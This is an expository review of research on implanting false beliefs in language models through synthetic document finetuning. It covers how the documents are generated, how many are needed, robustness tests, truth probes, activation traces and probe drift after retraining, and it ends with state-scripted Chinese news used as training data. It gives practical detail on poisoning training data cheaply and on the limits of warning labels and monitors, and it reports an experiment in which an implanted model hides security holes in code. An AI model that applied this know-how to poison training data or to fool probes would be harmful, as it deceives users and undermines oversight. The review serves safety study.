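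In April 2025, Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* and tested it mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They wanted to replace a model's dangerous knowledge, such as how to make ricin, with harmless falsehoods, and to set traps that would expose a badly behaved model. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues measured how much text the method needs and how well the false claims survive when someone challenges them.

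### From a false claim to 40,000 documents

The work starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. Wang and colleagues call this a universe context. One claim in the later experiments is that stock traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios derived from the Fibonacci sequence. Its universe context includes a discoverer, a study of 14 million trades, brain scans that explain the mechanism and a Swiss hedge fund that profits from it, all invented. The detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions the claim would otherwise raise. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, a reader might wonder whether a year would still be the same length.

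Language models do most of the remaining work:

1. A model reduces the universe context to a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks.
3. It turns each type into ideas for specific documents.
4. It writes several documents for each idea.
5. It criticises each draft and rewrites it.

Wang and colleagues originally reported that the last step, revision, substantially increased belief in the claim. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the drafts had not received the universe context. Some drafts were therefore inconsistent with that context, and the revision step had been repairing them. With the bug fixed, revision gave a more modest benefit.

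Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into the training data. They also put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss, so that the model learned to bring up the claim after the tag and not everywhere. Without these precautions, trained models often raised the subject when nobody had asked about it. For example, a model trained on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug in reply to a question about careers in healthcare policy. The precautions reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them. Heavy training on one product could therefore make a model mention it more often without changing how it rates the product, and an experimenter who only counted mentions could not tell the two effects apart.

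The documents are cheap to write. They average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them come to 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. An outsider would surely find it harder to get that much text into a developer's training data than to produce it.

There is some evidence that the results apply to human writing too. Wang and colleagues also taught models about real events that happened after the models' training data ended, and synthetic documents worked about as well as real ones, sometimes better.

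### How many documents it took

The required number depends on how strongly a claim conflicts with what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 claims into four types. (The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends.)

| Type of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes and use frozen butter |
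| Subtle technical error | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four |
| False event before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| False event after the cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, the Assad government in Syria crushed an uprising |

They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a single claim and gave it three tests. In the first, the model answers open questions about the subject, and a judge model decides whether each answer fits the false account or the true one. The second is a multiple-choice question with one true and one false option. In the third and hardest, called context comparison, the model reads full descriptions of both the true and the false world and chooses which is more likely to be real.

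Belief in the false claim usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. If the claim was a subtle error or an event before the cutoff, the model trained with 10,000 documents gave the false answer at a high rate on the first two tests. Egregious claims needed more text, and results for them and for context comparison were still improving between 10,000 and 40,000 documents.

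The experiment tested only four doses, so the threshold for a plausible claim could be anywhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Even 2,000 is a lot compared with some earlier results. The 250 documents that taught models a trigger phrase held about 420,000 tokens, and Gaber and colleagues needed only about 6,000 to teach invented facts scattered through web text. One likely reason is that a false claim has to replace an answer the model already has. But the experiments also used different models, learning rates and tests, and a universe context contains many connected claims, while each invented fact was a single statement.

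Half of the documents in these training runs were about one claim, a far higher share than any subject has in a developer's corpus. Slocum and colleagues also diluted 8,000 synthetic documents with more web text, and belief in the claims persisted. This agrees with the trigger experiments, in which the number of documents mattered more than their share. However, the amount of added web text was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

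#### Predicting which claims will take hold

The probability a model gives to a false claim before training partly predicts how much it will believe the claim afterward. For each of the 24 claims, the researchers recorded the original model's log probabilities for the true and false options in the multiple-choice test. The probability of the false option accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief after training (r² near 0.6) on most tests. The original model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the outcome less well. The probability a model already gives to the alternative is therefore a good first check on whether a few thousand documents could change its answer.

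Belief in a false claim depended more on the claim than on the size of the model. Across several families of open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief in six test claims was at least as high in larger models as in smaller ones. Wang and colleagues similarly found that belief in egregious claims was roughly the same in Claude 3 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, so the trend may not extend to the best current ones.

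### What can replace volume

A model can be trained once on many different documents or repeatedly on a few. To compare these options, Slocum and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and reduced the number of distinct documents. For the more plausible claims, they could use substantially fewer distinct documents without weakening the effect.

The cut did weaken the effect for egregious claims, such as the claim that code reviewers routinely skip any code below a comment that tells them to ignore it. The model's answers to open questions fitted this claim 80% of the time with 40,000 documents, but 50% of the time with 2,000 documents that were each used about 20 times in training. A writer with a few thousand documents and a plausible claim might therefore get the effect of a much larger collection, but only if the developer's training run repeated those documents. Developers usually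 try to remove duplicates, though some, like the makers of Olmo 3, deliberately repeat text that they consider good.

#### Variety and consistency

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. At the low end, the training text consisted only of paraphrases of the universe context. More variety made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved results on indirect questions, where the model had to apply the claim to something else.

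They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that a varied collection about oven temperatures probably includes recipes, equipment manuals and business plans, so a test that asks for a recipe is closer to something the model has already read. Either way, paraphrases can teach a model to repeat a slogan, but teaching it to act on a claim requires documents that show the claim in use.

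In another experiment, the researchers had Claude revise poor drafts with a different aim each time. The drafts contradicted the universe context, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent and stating the claim more directly both helped substantially, while making them look more realistic helped much less. This fits the bug that Wang and colleagues found, since their revision step had mostly been correcting contradictions.

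#### Credible sources and warning labels

The apparent credibility of the sources had little effect. Slocum and colleagues made three versions of their documents. One cited well-known people and institutions, one cited believable invented ones, and one left out all names and affiliations. All three worked equally well. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, particularly context comparison, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

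This seems to contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to give more weight to reliable sources. But all the synthetic documents in a training run supported the same claim, so credible sources never contradicted doubtful ones. Documents on a contested subject do disagree, so credibility could matter more there.

The researchers put a notice at the top of every document describing it as synthetic text inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models could easily identify them as false, so a failure to understand the notices doesn't explain the limited effect.

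A web page that reprints a rumour under a warning label might therefore still teach a model the rumour. An ordinary fact-check is probably safer because it argues against the false claim throughout, whereas these documents supported it in every line after the notice.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the effect completely with one change, which was to replace the documents with example conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend the false account was true. After this training, the model gave its normal answers once the instruction was gone. They suspect that the training changed only how the model plays a role. Conversations without the instruction could implant claims as effectively as documents did, provided the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, so the conversation format was not what prevented the effect.

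### Whether the claim affects other answers

Repeating a false statement is a weak sign of belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore built three tests in which the claim is relevant but the question does not state it. They illustrate them with the oven temperature:

- In a downstream task, the model writes code for a smart oven or builds a web page with a recipe.
- A question about causal implications asks what follows from the claim, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
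- A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of a quantity that depends on the claim through several steps. A bakery's maintenance budget, for instance, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Trained models often used the false claim in downstream tasks, except when the claim was egregious. They had clearly done more than memorise a sentence, because the claims also affected their answers to causal questions and Fermi estimates. In one case, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

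All the documents were in English, but models also gave the false answers just as often to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Gaber and colleagues, by contrast, found that an exposure in another language was worth at most 5.9% of one in the question's own language. The two results may be compatible, because 5.9% of 40,000 documents is about 2,400, which is within the range where belief appeared. Llama 3.3 is also much larger than the models Gaber and colleagues trained.

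False events after the cutoff are the least informative of the four types, because the original model often already preferred the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so a version in which they did not happen seemed more likely. On open questions about these events, the original model refused to answer about 50% of the time and the trained models about 20%. The scores exclude these refusals.

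The judge's rules affect the other scores in a similar way. The researchers generally discard answers that do not clearly fit either account. If 30 of a model's 100 answers fit the false account, 10 fit the true one and 60 are unclear, the reported belief rate would be 75%, although only 30% of all the answers fit the false account. High rates in these experiments therefore show how common the false account is among the clear answers, not among all answers.

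### Whether the claim survives a challenge

Other tests challenge the model on the claim. In the mildest, the prompt includes a warning that someone has just finetuned the model on something false, and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in models trained on documents.

Self-critique showed larger differences between the types of claim. In this test, the model reads a passage containing the false claim and has to identify the error. For most claims, the trained models failed to find it. When asked to correct such a passage, one model that had learned a false result for the Kansas vote questioned whether courts were still blocking an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed, although 59% of voters had rejected it. Egregious claims held up much less well on this test, and models sometimes found the error more easily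 when the instructions attributed the passage to another model. Egregious claims also held up poorly in context comparison, where the model could read the true account beside the false one.

In the debate test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. Trained models mostly kept to the false account, often citing details from the universe context. When the researchers pointed to real facts that conflicted with a claim, the models typically gave a vague explanation of how both could be true.

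Extra reasoning hardly changed belief either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Its reasoning switched between the true and false accounts in at most 10% of cases, and for the more plausible claims it usually switched from true to false. Current models reason for much longer, and their developers may have trained them to check their own assumptions, so this result could easily be out of date.

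Contradictory evidence reduced belief in the false claim much more than argument did. In one test, the model acted as an agent with a web search tool, and its belief fell substantially when a simulated search returned the full true account. The original model was about as easily swayed by a false account that arrived in the same way, so this drop does not show that the trained model had retained the truth. It does suggest that an assistant could correct many errors from its training by looking up good sources, but could also introduce new ones by looking up bad sources.

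These results have two statistical weaknesses. The error bars show variation between claims, not between training runs with different seeds. The main comparison is with the original model rather than a matched control. This matters less here than in a study of opinions, because training on ordinary web pages is very unlikely to make a model recommend frozen butter.

### Whether a false statement in the prompt would do the same

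The strongest reason to doubt the behavioural tests is that a model can pass some of them without being trained on the false fact. If a prompt contains a false statement, the model may go along with it. A test that a model can pass this way can't distinguish belief from compliance.

Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 prompts for each claim, all meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. Models given these prompts did about as well as trained models on downstream tasks, causal questions and Fermi estimates. So when a model applies a claim to related questions, that alone is not evidence that it believes the claim.

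Wang and colleagues found the same thing in a different setting. They trained a model to believe that reviewers always ignore code below a certain comment, then instructed it to hide security holes in its code. The model sometimes added the comment, but when it could compare the true and false accounts, it almost never chose the false one. Putting the claim about reviewers in the prompt also made the model use the comment.

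Slocum and colleagues report that in the harder tests, prompted models abandon the false claims under pressure while trained models keep them. Instructing the models to answer from first principles greatly reduced prompted models' belief in the false claims but had only a slight effect on trained models. Prompted models also often gave up the claims during debates.

This comparison is not quite fair because a prompted model has both the false statement and the instruction to doubt it in its prompt, so the instruction can cancel the statement. A trained model has no such statement in its prompt. If it keeps asserting the claim after being told to doubt it, that shows the claim is stored in the weights, but it is weaker evidence that the model treats the claim as true.

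Slocum and colleagues made a better comparison by writing scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm, so that a model's training to avoid harm would conflict with pretending. A model that was told to pretend, but not trained on the synthetic documents, gave the false answer much less often than the trained model did, both for subtle errors and for events before the cutoff. This is fairly good evidence that the trained models were not just pretending.

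This evidence is not conclusive, because extra training can also make a model less careful about harm. When Wang and colleagues trained models on false information about dangerous subjects, the score on one safety test fell from 0.96 to 0.90. That fall seems too small to explain the whole difference, but training a model in the same way on an unrelated claim would have shown how much the extra training itself contributed. The next section covers separate evidence from measurements of the models' activations.

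Whether a model believes a false fact or is only acting as if it does matters a great deal to a safety researcher who wants to deceive the model during a test, but less to a company or government that wants to know what assistants tell the public. Ordinary users do not put a convincing false account in their prompts, so training determines whether they see the false answer.

### Using 200 to 500 documents per fact

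Training a new model for every false claim is expensive. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They generated about 200 to 500 documents for each of roughly a thousand facts, and put the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They tested the model, Qwen3-8B, on 25 false facts that had not appeared in its training. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each test fact on 10,000 documents without the tag.

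The belief rate counts an answer only if it agrees with the false fact and does not cite the prompt as its source. The single model came close to the separate models on causal questions and Fermi estimates, except for events after the cutoff. In downstream tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than they did. It was also weaker on questions that assumed the true account and in conversations where the user pushed back.

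Each separate model was trained on 10,000 documents about the fact it was tested on. The single model was trained on none about that fact, which appeared only in its prompt, so this result doesn't compare the effect of 500 documents about a fact with that of 10,000. The single model learned to treat tagged statements in general as true, from a total of nearly 500,000 documents.

The same caution applies to the previous section's belief rates of 0.28 for 100 documents per fact and 0.32 for 500. They come from a smaller version of this experiment with 40 training facts, and also measure belief in other facts that appeared only in the model's prompt. The previous section gave 0.08 as the rate for one document per fact, following the text that accompanies the results table, but the table lists 0.08 for the original model and 0.21 for one document. None of these rates measure how many documents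 a model needs to learn a claim stated in those documents.

The number of different facts mattered more than the number of documents about each. With 100 documents per fact, belief on simple questions rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In a test with 80 facts, training also raised the share of conversations in which the model still asserted a prompted false statement after two objections, from 0.6% to 47%. A model can therefore keep asserting a prompted claim when challenged, which makes such persistence a less reliable sign that the claim itself is in the weights.

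Training on 10,000 documents about one false fact also made models more likely to treat invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including 24 that the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave these made-up things an average probability of 0.008 of being real, while the models trained on a single false fact gave them an average of 0.343. The trained models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had not clearly changed.

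Some of the measured belief may therefore come from a general tendency to accept unfamiliar claims rather than from something learned about the subject. This is most likely to matter for claims about obscure products, places or people, because the model knows little that could contradict them. A control model trained on the same number of documents about a different false claim would show how much of the belief comes from this tendency.

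## What changes inside the model

A model that repeats a false claim may still process it differently from what it learned in ordinary training. A model can pass many behavioural tests just by going along with a claim in its prompt, so researchers have also looked for signs of belief in its activations.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To build one, a researcher collects a few hundred statements already known to be true or false, such as correct and incorrect translations of Spanish words, and runs each one through the model. The researcher records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. Each statement becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe is a direction in that space that separates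 the true statements from the false ones.

The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract one average from the other:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Here μ(true) is the average of the activations for the true statements and μ(false) the average for the false ones. If m is the midpoint between the two averages, a new statement with activations a gets:

score = w · (a − m)

probability of "true" = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

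Suppose a model had only two activations per statement, and the researcher had two true and two false statements. If the average activations are (3, 2) for the true statements and (1, 1) for the false ones, their difference w is (2, 1) and their midpoint m is (2, 1.5).

| Statement | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True, first | (2, 3) | +1.5 |
| True, second | (4, 1) | +3.5 |
| False, first | (0, 2) | −3.5 |
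| False, second | (2, 0) | −1.5 |
| New | (3, 1.5) | +2.0 |

The probe gives the new statement an 88% probability of being true.

Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which finds the direction that best classifies the training statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that logistic regression was among the most accurate and the difference of means did reasonably well. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of all the models. The direction also seems to affect the model's behavior. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) credits Marks and Tegmark with showing this by intervening on the direction.

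### Implanted claims under a probe

Slocum and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 statements that assigned things to categories, such as calling an airline a company. They applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim. They counted a question as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

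By this measure, the models believed most of the claims they had learned from synthetic documents, except the most egregious ones. But models that had only read a persuasive prompt also scored highly. Since prompted models often drop a claim under pressure, a high score on this probe is weak evidence of lasting belief. However, when the researchers told the models to scrutinise what they knew, the probe's belief rate fell further for prompted models than for trained ones.

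The researchers ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that separated the false claims from real knowledge. They trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on 20 false and 20 true claims, using 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every subject. They implanted true claims so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising material from synthetic documents.

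This probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers removed the implanted true claims from the probe's training data, it detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff, though two still largely passed as genuine. Synthetic documents therefore seem to leave a detectable trace in the model whether their claims are true or false.

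A probe's ability to separate a claim from real knowledge does not prove that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues investigated what the strict probe relied on by breaking down a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components people can interpret. Some components responded to false statements and conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal and conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference. It may have been detecting claims that the documents presented as astonishing.

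The evidence for the claims that passed is also a little weaker than "indistinguishable" suggests. A probe with thousands of parameters, trained on only 59 subjects, could miss a direction that exists. The strict test also used a smaller model than the first test did, and trained it on 1.6 million synthetic documents without any ordinary web text, so the two results come from different training setups.

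#### Reading activations as words

Sutradhar and Roger used their Jacobian lens, which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words they make more likely at the output. This method does not need a set of labelled statements. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model produced an answer.

In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. A model trained on synthetic documents about one false fact still showed this pattern for other false facts, but not for the one it had learned. This is some of the best evidence that such training changes how a model treats that particular claim, because a general loss of scepticism would have affected the other facts too.

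The lens and the standard probe also gave different results for models that had only read a false statement in a prompt. The lens showed signs of rejection, while Slocum and colleagues' probe showed apparent belief. The models and prompts differed, and Slocum and colleagues had chosen their prompts to be convincing. Sutradhar and Roger also fitted their lens only to the original model, so it may translate the retrained models' activations less accurately.

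### The spread to neighbouring statements

A person who learns that astronomers have found a new planet will also expect school textbooks to change. One experiment used truth probes to test whether implanted claims spread to related claims in this way in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The experimenter trained each model on one of three false claims: that cakes should be baked according to a set of wrong instructions (40,000 documents), that a dwarf planet was discovered in 2024 (60,000), or that arithmetic results depend on location (80,000).

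Each claim had 20 statements that it makes more likely without guaranteeing them, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath. A difference-of-means probe on the middle layer assigned each statement a probability before and after training.

| Claim | Model | Claim itself | Implied statements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
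| Cake baking | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

All six models moved towards the claim. In the smaller model, statements implied by the claim moved about half as far as the claim did, on average. In the larger one they moved less than a tenth as far, and only the arithmetic claim clearly spread to the statements it implied. Unrelated statements mostly stayed the same in the larger model, but some changed in the smaller one, so the smaller model's wider spread may be partly due to a lack of precision.

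These results seem to conflict with the behavioural tests, in which much larger models often applied false claims to related questions. One possible reason is that the implied statements were only loosely connected to the claims. A model could accept the claim about the dwarf planet and still reasonably doubt that schools had updated their curricula within a year.

#### The starting probability

Probabilities rose most for statements that started low and fell most for those that started high. The rank correlation between the starting probability and the change was −0.67 for implied statements and −0.39 for negations. Probabilities near 0 or 1 before training were therefore not necessarily stable.

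Some of this would happen without any change in belief, because when a noisy measurement gives an unusually low first value, the second tends to be higher. But the unrelated statements showed no such trend, which suggests that noise does not fully explain the result.

This pattern may be consistent with Slocum and colleagues' finding that plausible claims were easier to implant, because they measured how strongly the model believed a claim after training, while this experiment measured the change in belief. In the smaller model, the dwarf planet claim had the highest final value in the table, 0.99, but one of the smallest changes, because it started at 0.94. It probably started that high because the probe was responding to how plausible the statement sounded, since the planet was invented and the model had not yet been trained on any text about it.

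#### A weaker line between true and false

Training on false claims also narrowed the gap in probability between 40 plainly true and false statements on other subjects. In the original 8B model, the true statements had an average probability of 0.90 and the false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. The gap fell to 0.78 after training on the cake claim, 0.73 after training on the planet claim and 0.67 after training on the arithmetic claim. It was 0.88 or 0.89 after training on airline dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations.

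A control model trained on mathematics problems ended up with a gap of 0.75, about the same as the models trained on false claims, so a change of subject matter can evidently affect the gap as much as false content can. The gap is therefore not good evidence that learning falsehoods damages a model's general grasp of truth, although such damage would fit Sutradhar and Roger's finding that models trained on falsehoods more often treat invented things as real. The gap also shrank as the number of documents increased, but each claim had a different number of documents, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that number from the effect of the subject.

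### Where in the network the answer changes

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text that gave wrong answers to well-known questions, such as "okapi" for the striped animal related to horses. They define a belief shift as a change in the model's internal representation from favouring a true statement to favouring a false one, or the reverse. In their experimental design, however, they place the shift at the point where the model's answers switch to the false version across several forms of question, which need not coincide with the internal change.

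The measure of the model's preference is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. It is not corrected for length, so a longer answer such as "cluster headache" starts at a disadvantage to "migraine".

The false examples made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training text. At 10%, the models gave the false answer 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most models gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% and 100%, they gave it 79% to 91% of the time. Larger models were not consistently less likely to give the false answer. The 3-billion-weight model gave it least often overall, and the largest model gave it most often at 90%.

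A 10% share could still be a lot of text about each fact, because the training set covered only 52 facts. At 1,024 tokens per step, the late checkpoint that Churina and colleagues examined had been trained on at most 12 million tokens, or about 230,000 per fact. They also did not test a share of zero, so there is no matched control to show how often training on text in these styles would produce wrong answers by itself.

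The share at which the model gave a false answer depended heavily on the form of the question. In a worked example about the puck used in hockey, the model answered "ball" at a 10% share when it had to complete a sentence, but only at 100% when it was asked directly. A single threshold for this belief shift would therefore mean little.

#### Two paths through the layers

Churina and colleagues used a logit lens to follow an answer through the network. This method treats each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into probabilities for the next word. They compared an early training checkpoint with a late one. For the zebra question, both checkpoints favored "zebra" in the first layers, but the late checkpoint switched to "okapi" at layer 9 and favored it more strongly in the remaining layers. For the question of which animal runs fastest, both checkpoints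 strongly favored "cheetah" in the first layers. In the late checkpoint, that preference weakened through the middle layers but did not collapse until about layer 26.

These two paths were chosen as illustrations and may not be typical. If they are, false training text does not change one fixed place where a model stores its facts. The lens also compares only the first token of each answer, and early layers may hold information in a form that the final layer's conversion misreads. Churina and colleagues call for causal tests. One such test would be to copy the early checkpoint's activations at layer 9 into the later model and see whether "zebra" came back.

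### Traces on unrelated text

A researcher can also compare activations before and after training without deciding in advance what to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 models that other training had altered in known ways, 20 of them with false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and computed:

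difference = activations after training − activations before training

They averaged this over random web pages at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. If training had changed only how the model handles text about cakes, that average should contain almost nothing about cakes.

When the researchers converted the differences in activations into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. They also magnified the difference and added it to a model's activations as it wrote. With this addition, a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents began writing something like a baking manual when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

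An AI agent with this information identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes whatever the input. When they removed this component, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

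#### Why a trace is not an opinion

The trace shows the subject of the training documents but not what the model learned about it. The words the method recovered from the cake model included "culinary" and "masterful", which would fit correct baking advice just as well. A model trained on glowing reviews of a car and one trained on hostile reviews would presumably both show traces of the car's name.

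Mixing in ordinary text can weaken the trace while leaving much of the model's belief in the false facts. Minder and colleagues added web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents, and even 4,000 pages substantially reduced the trace. With 40,000 pages, the agents' average grade was at most 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject. Belief in the false facts also fell, sharply in a small Llama model but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Slocum and colleagues used the same one-to-one mix in their main experiments, and their models still adopted most of the claims. A weak trace is therefore no evidence that the training failed to change the model's answers.

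Slocum and colleagues also found that models mentioned the implanted subject about equally often when asked what *true* information they had recently learned and when asked what *false* information they had recently learned. This suggests that training made the subject easy to recall without marking it as true or false. To isolate an opinion, an experimenter could train a control model on the same number of documents about the same subject, but with the opposite view, and subtract its activations from those of the first model. The shared subject would largely cancel out, leaving mostly the difference in attitude.

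In the two-number model from earlier, training can leave a large trace without changing a truth probe's score. If training added (−1, 2) to the activations of every statement, anyone comparing activations before and after training would see a clear difference. But the new statement would move to (2, 3.5) and still score +2.

### Whether the probe measures truth

A probe fitted to separate true statements from false ones may instead learn another difference between them, such as wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with classifiers that used only the words of a statement and had no access to a model. On most of the standard sets of true and false statements, these classifiers did little better than guessing, so wording does not explain the high accuracy reported for probes on those sets.

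Applying a probe to a new kind of statement is riskier. A words-only classifier fitted to statements that one number is larger than another got every statement wrong when the comparison changed to "smaller than". The published probes got 7% right on the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights and 55% on the version with 70 billion. The 7% score is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the smaller model's probe had learned something like the order of the numbers.

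Negation causes a similar failure. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes fitted to simple statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they got almost all of the negated versions wrong. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, which most of the belief experiments used. Still, high accuracy on statements like those used for fitting does not guarantee accuracy on other kinds of statements.

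Familiarity is harder to rule out as an explanation for probe results on implanted claims. After training on 40,000 documents, the model is familiar with the advice to bake cakes at 450°F, so a probe that tracked familiarity would classify it as true. Common myths are a useful check because they are familiar but false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) more generally recommends testing cases in which the possible explanations predict different results. Slocum and colleagues' strict probe partly meets this standard, because its true and false implanted claims had equal numbers of training documents.

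A probe may also miss some kinds of falsehood altogether. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B carried over well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Fitting one probe to all the types together solved the problem, so it helps to fit probes on varied statements.

#### Using a probe after retraining

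A probe fitted to the original model may misclassify statements in the retrained one. Suppose training lowered the first number by 2 for every statement in the two-number model. The old probe would classify both true statements as false, and the new statement's probability would fall from 88% to 12%. But true and false statements would be as far apart as before, and a new probe would classify them correctly. An experimenter who used only the old probe would wrongly report that the model's belief had collapsed.

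Several tests from 2026 found this kind of drift, mostly with probes for safety-related properties rather than truth. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), small updates that trained Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests lowered standard probes' scores by about 8 to 10 points out of 100 on a measure of how well they rank cases. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a far greater loss, with probes falling almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A simple correction, fitted to paired activations from the model before and after that training, restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) likewise recovered most of the loss by fitting new probes, so the information had usually moved rather than vanished.

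Other studies found that probes can still work after a model is trained further. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts keep working on models derived from the original. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship carried over from base models to their post-trained versions with little loss when they read activations within the text, but less well when they read activations at the position where the model forms its answer. The amount of drift appears to depend on the training and on which position the probe reads, so each experiment has to measure it.

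The experiment on neighbouring statements checked for drift. New probes pointed in much the same direction as the old ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the blurring of true and false remained. But a new probe can pick up side effects of the training. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), training on wrong answers made honest and dishonest conditions easier to separate, and the increase may come partly from traces of the fine-tuning itself. An experimenter can guard against both errors by reporting results from the old probe and a new one, for both the trained model and a matched control.

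Even a perfect truth probe would measure only part of how a model represents a topic. Whether a country is admirable or a brand is stylish has no agreed answer, so researchers have no labelled true and false statements on which to train the probe. They could instead train one on favourable and unfavourable descriptions of other countries or brands. That probe would have to pass the same checks for wording, familiarity and drift, and researchers would still need to confirm any shift in its score against the model's answers.

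## State-scripted news and answers about Chinese politics

Political views can't be marked right or wrong, so experiments on them usually compare one model's answers with another's. Waight and colleagues did this for news that the Chinese government scripted. Their 2026 article in *Nature* contains six studies. In the third, they changed a model's training text and measured the effect. In the other five, they looked for state-coordinated text in existing training data and tested how commercial models answer political questions.

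### Scripted news and two comparison sets

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party and other central bodies sometimes direct newspapers to print articles from an official script. Earlier work had traced many newspaper articles to such scripts. For the training experiment, the researchers took about a million articles that 46 Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022, of which 5.6% were probably scripted. They then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model that had read very little Chinese, further pretraining on one of three sets of text:

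- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages of similar length, excluding any that shared much wording with state-coordinated text

Training used LoRA and ran for 1,000 updates of 64 examples each. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 updates, which gave them ten copies trained on between 6,400 and 64,000 examples. They then gave these copies and the original model the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that the models could answer questions.

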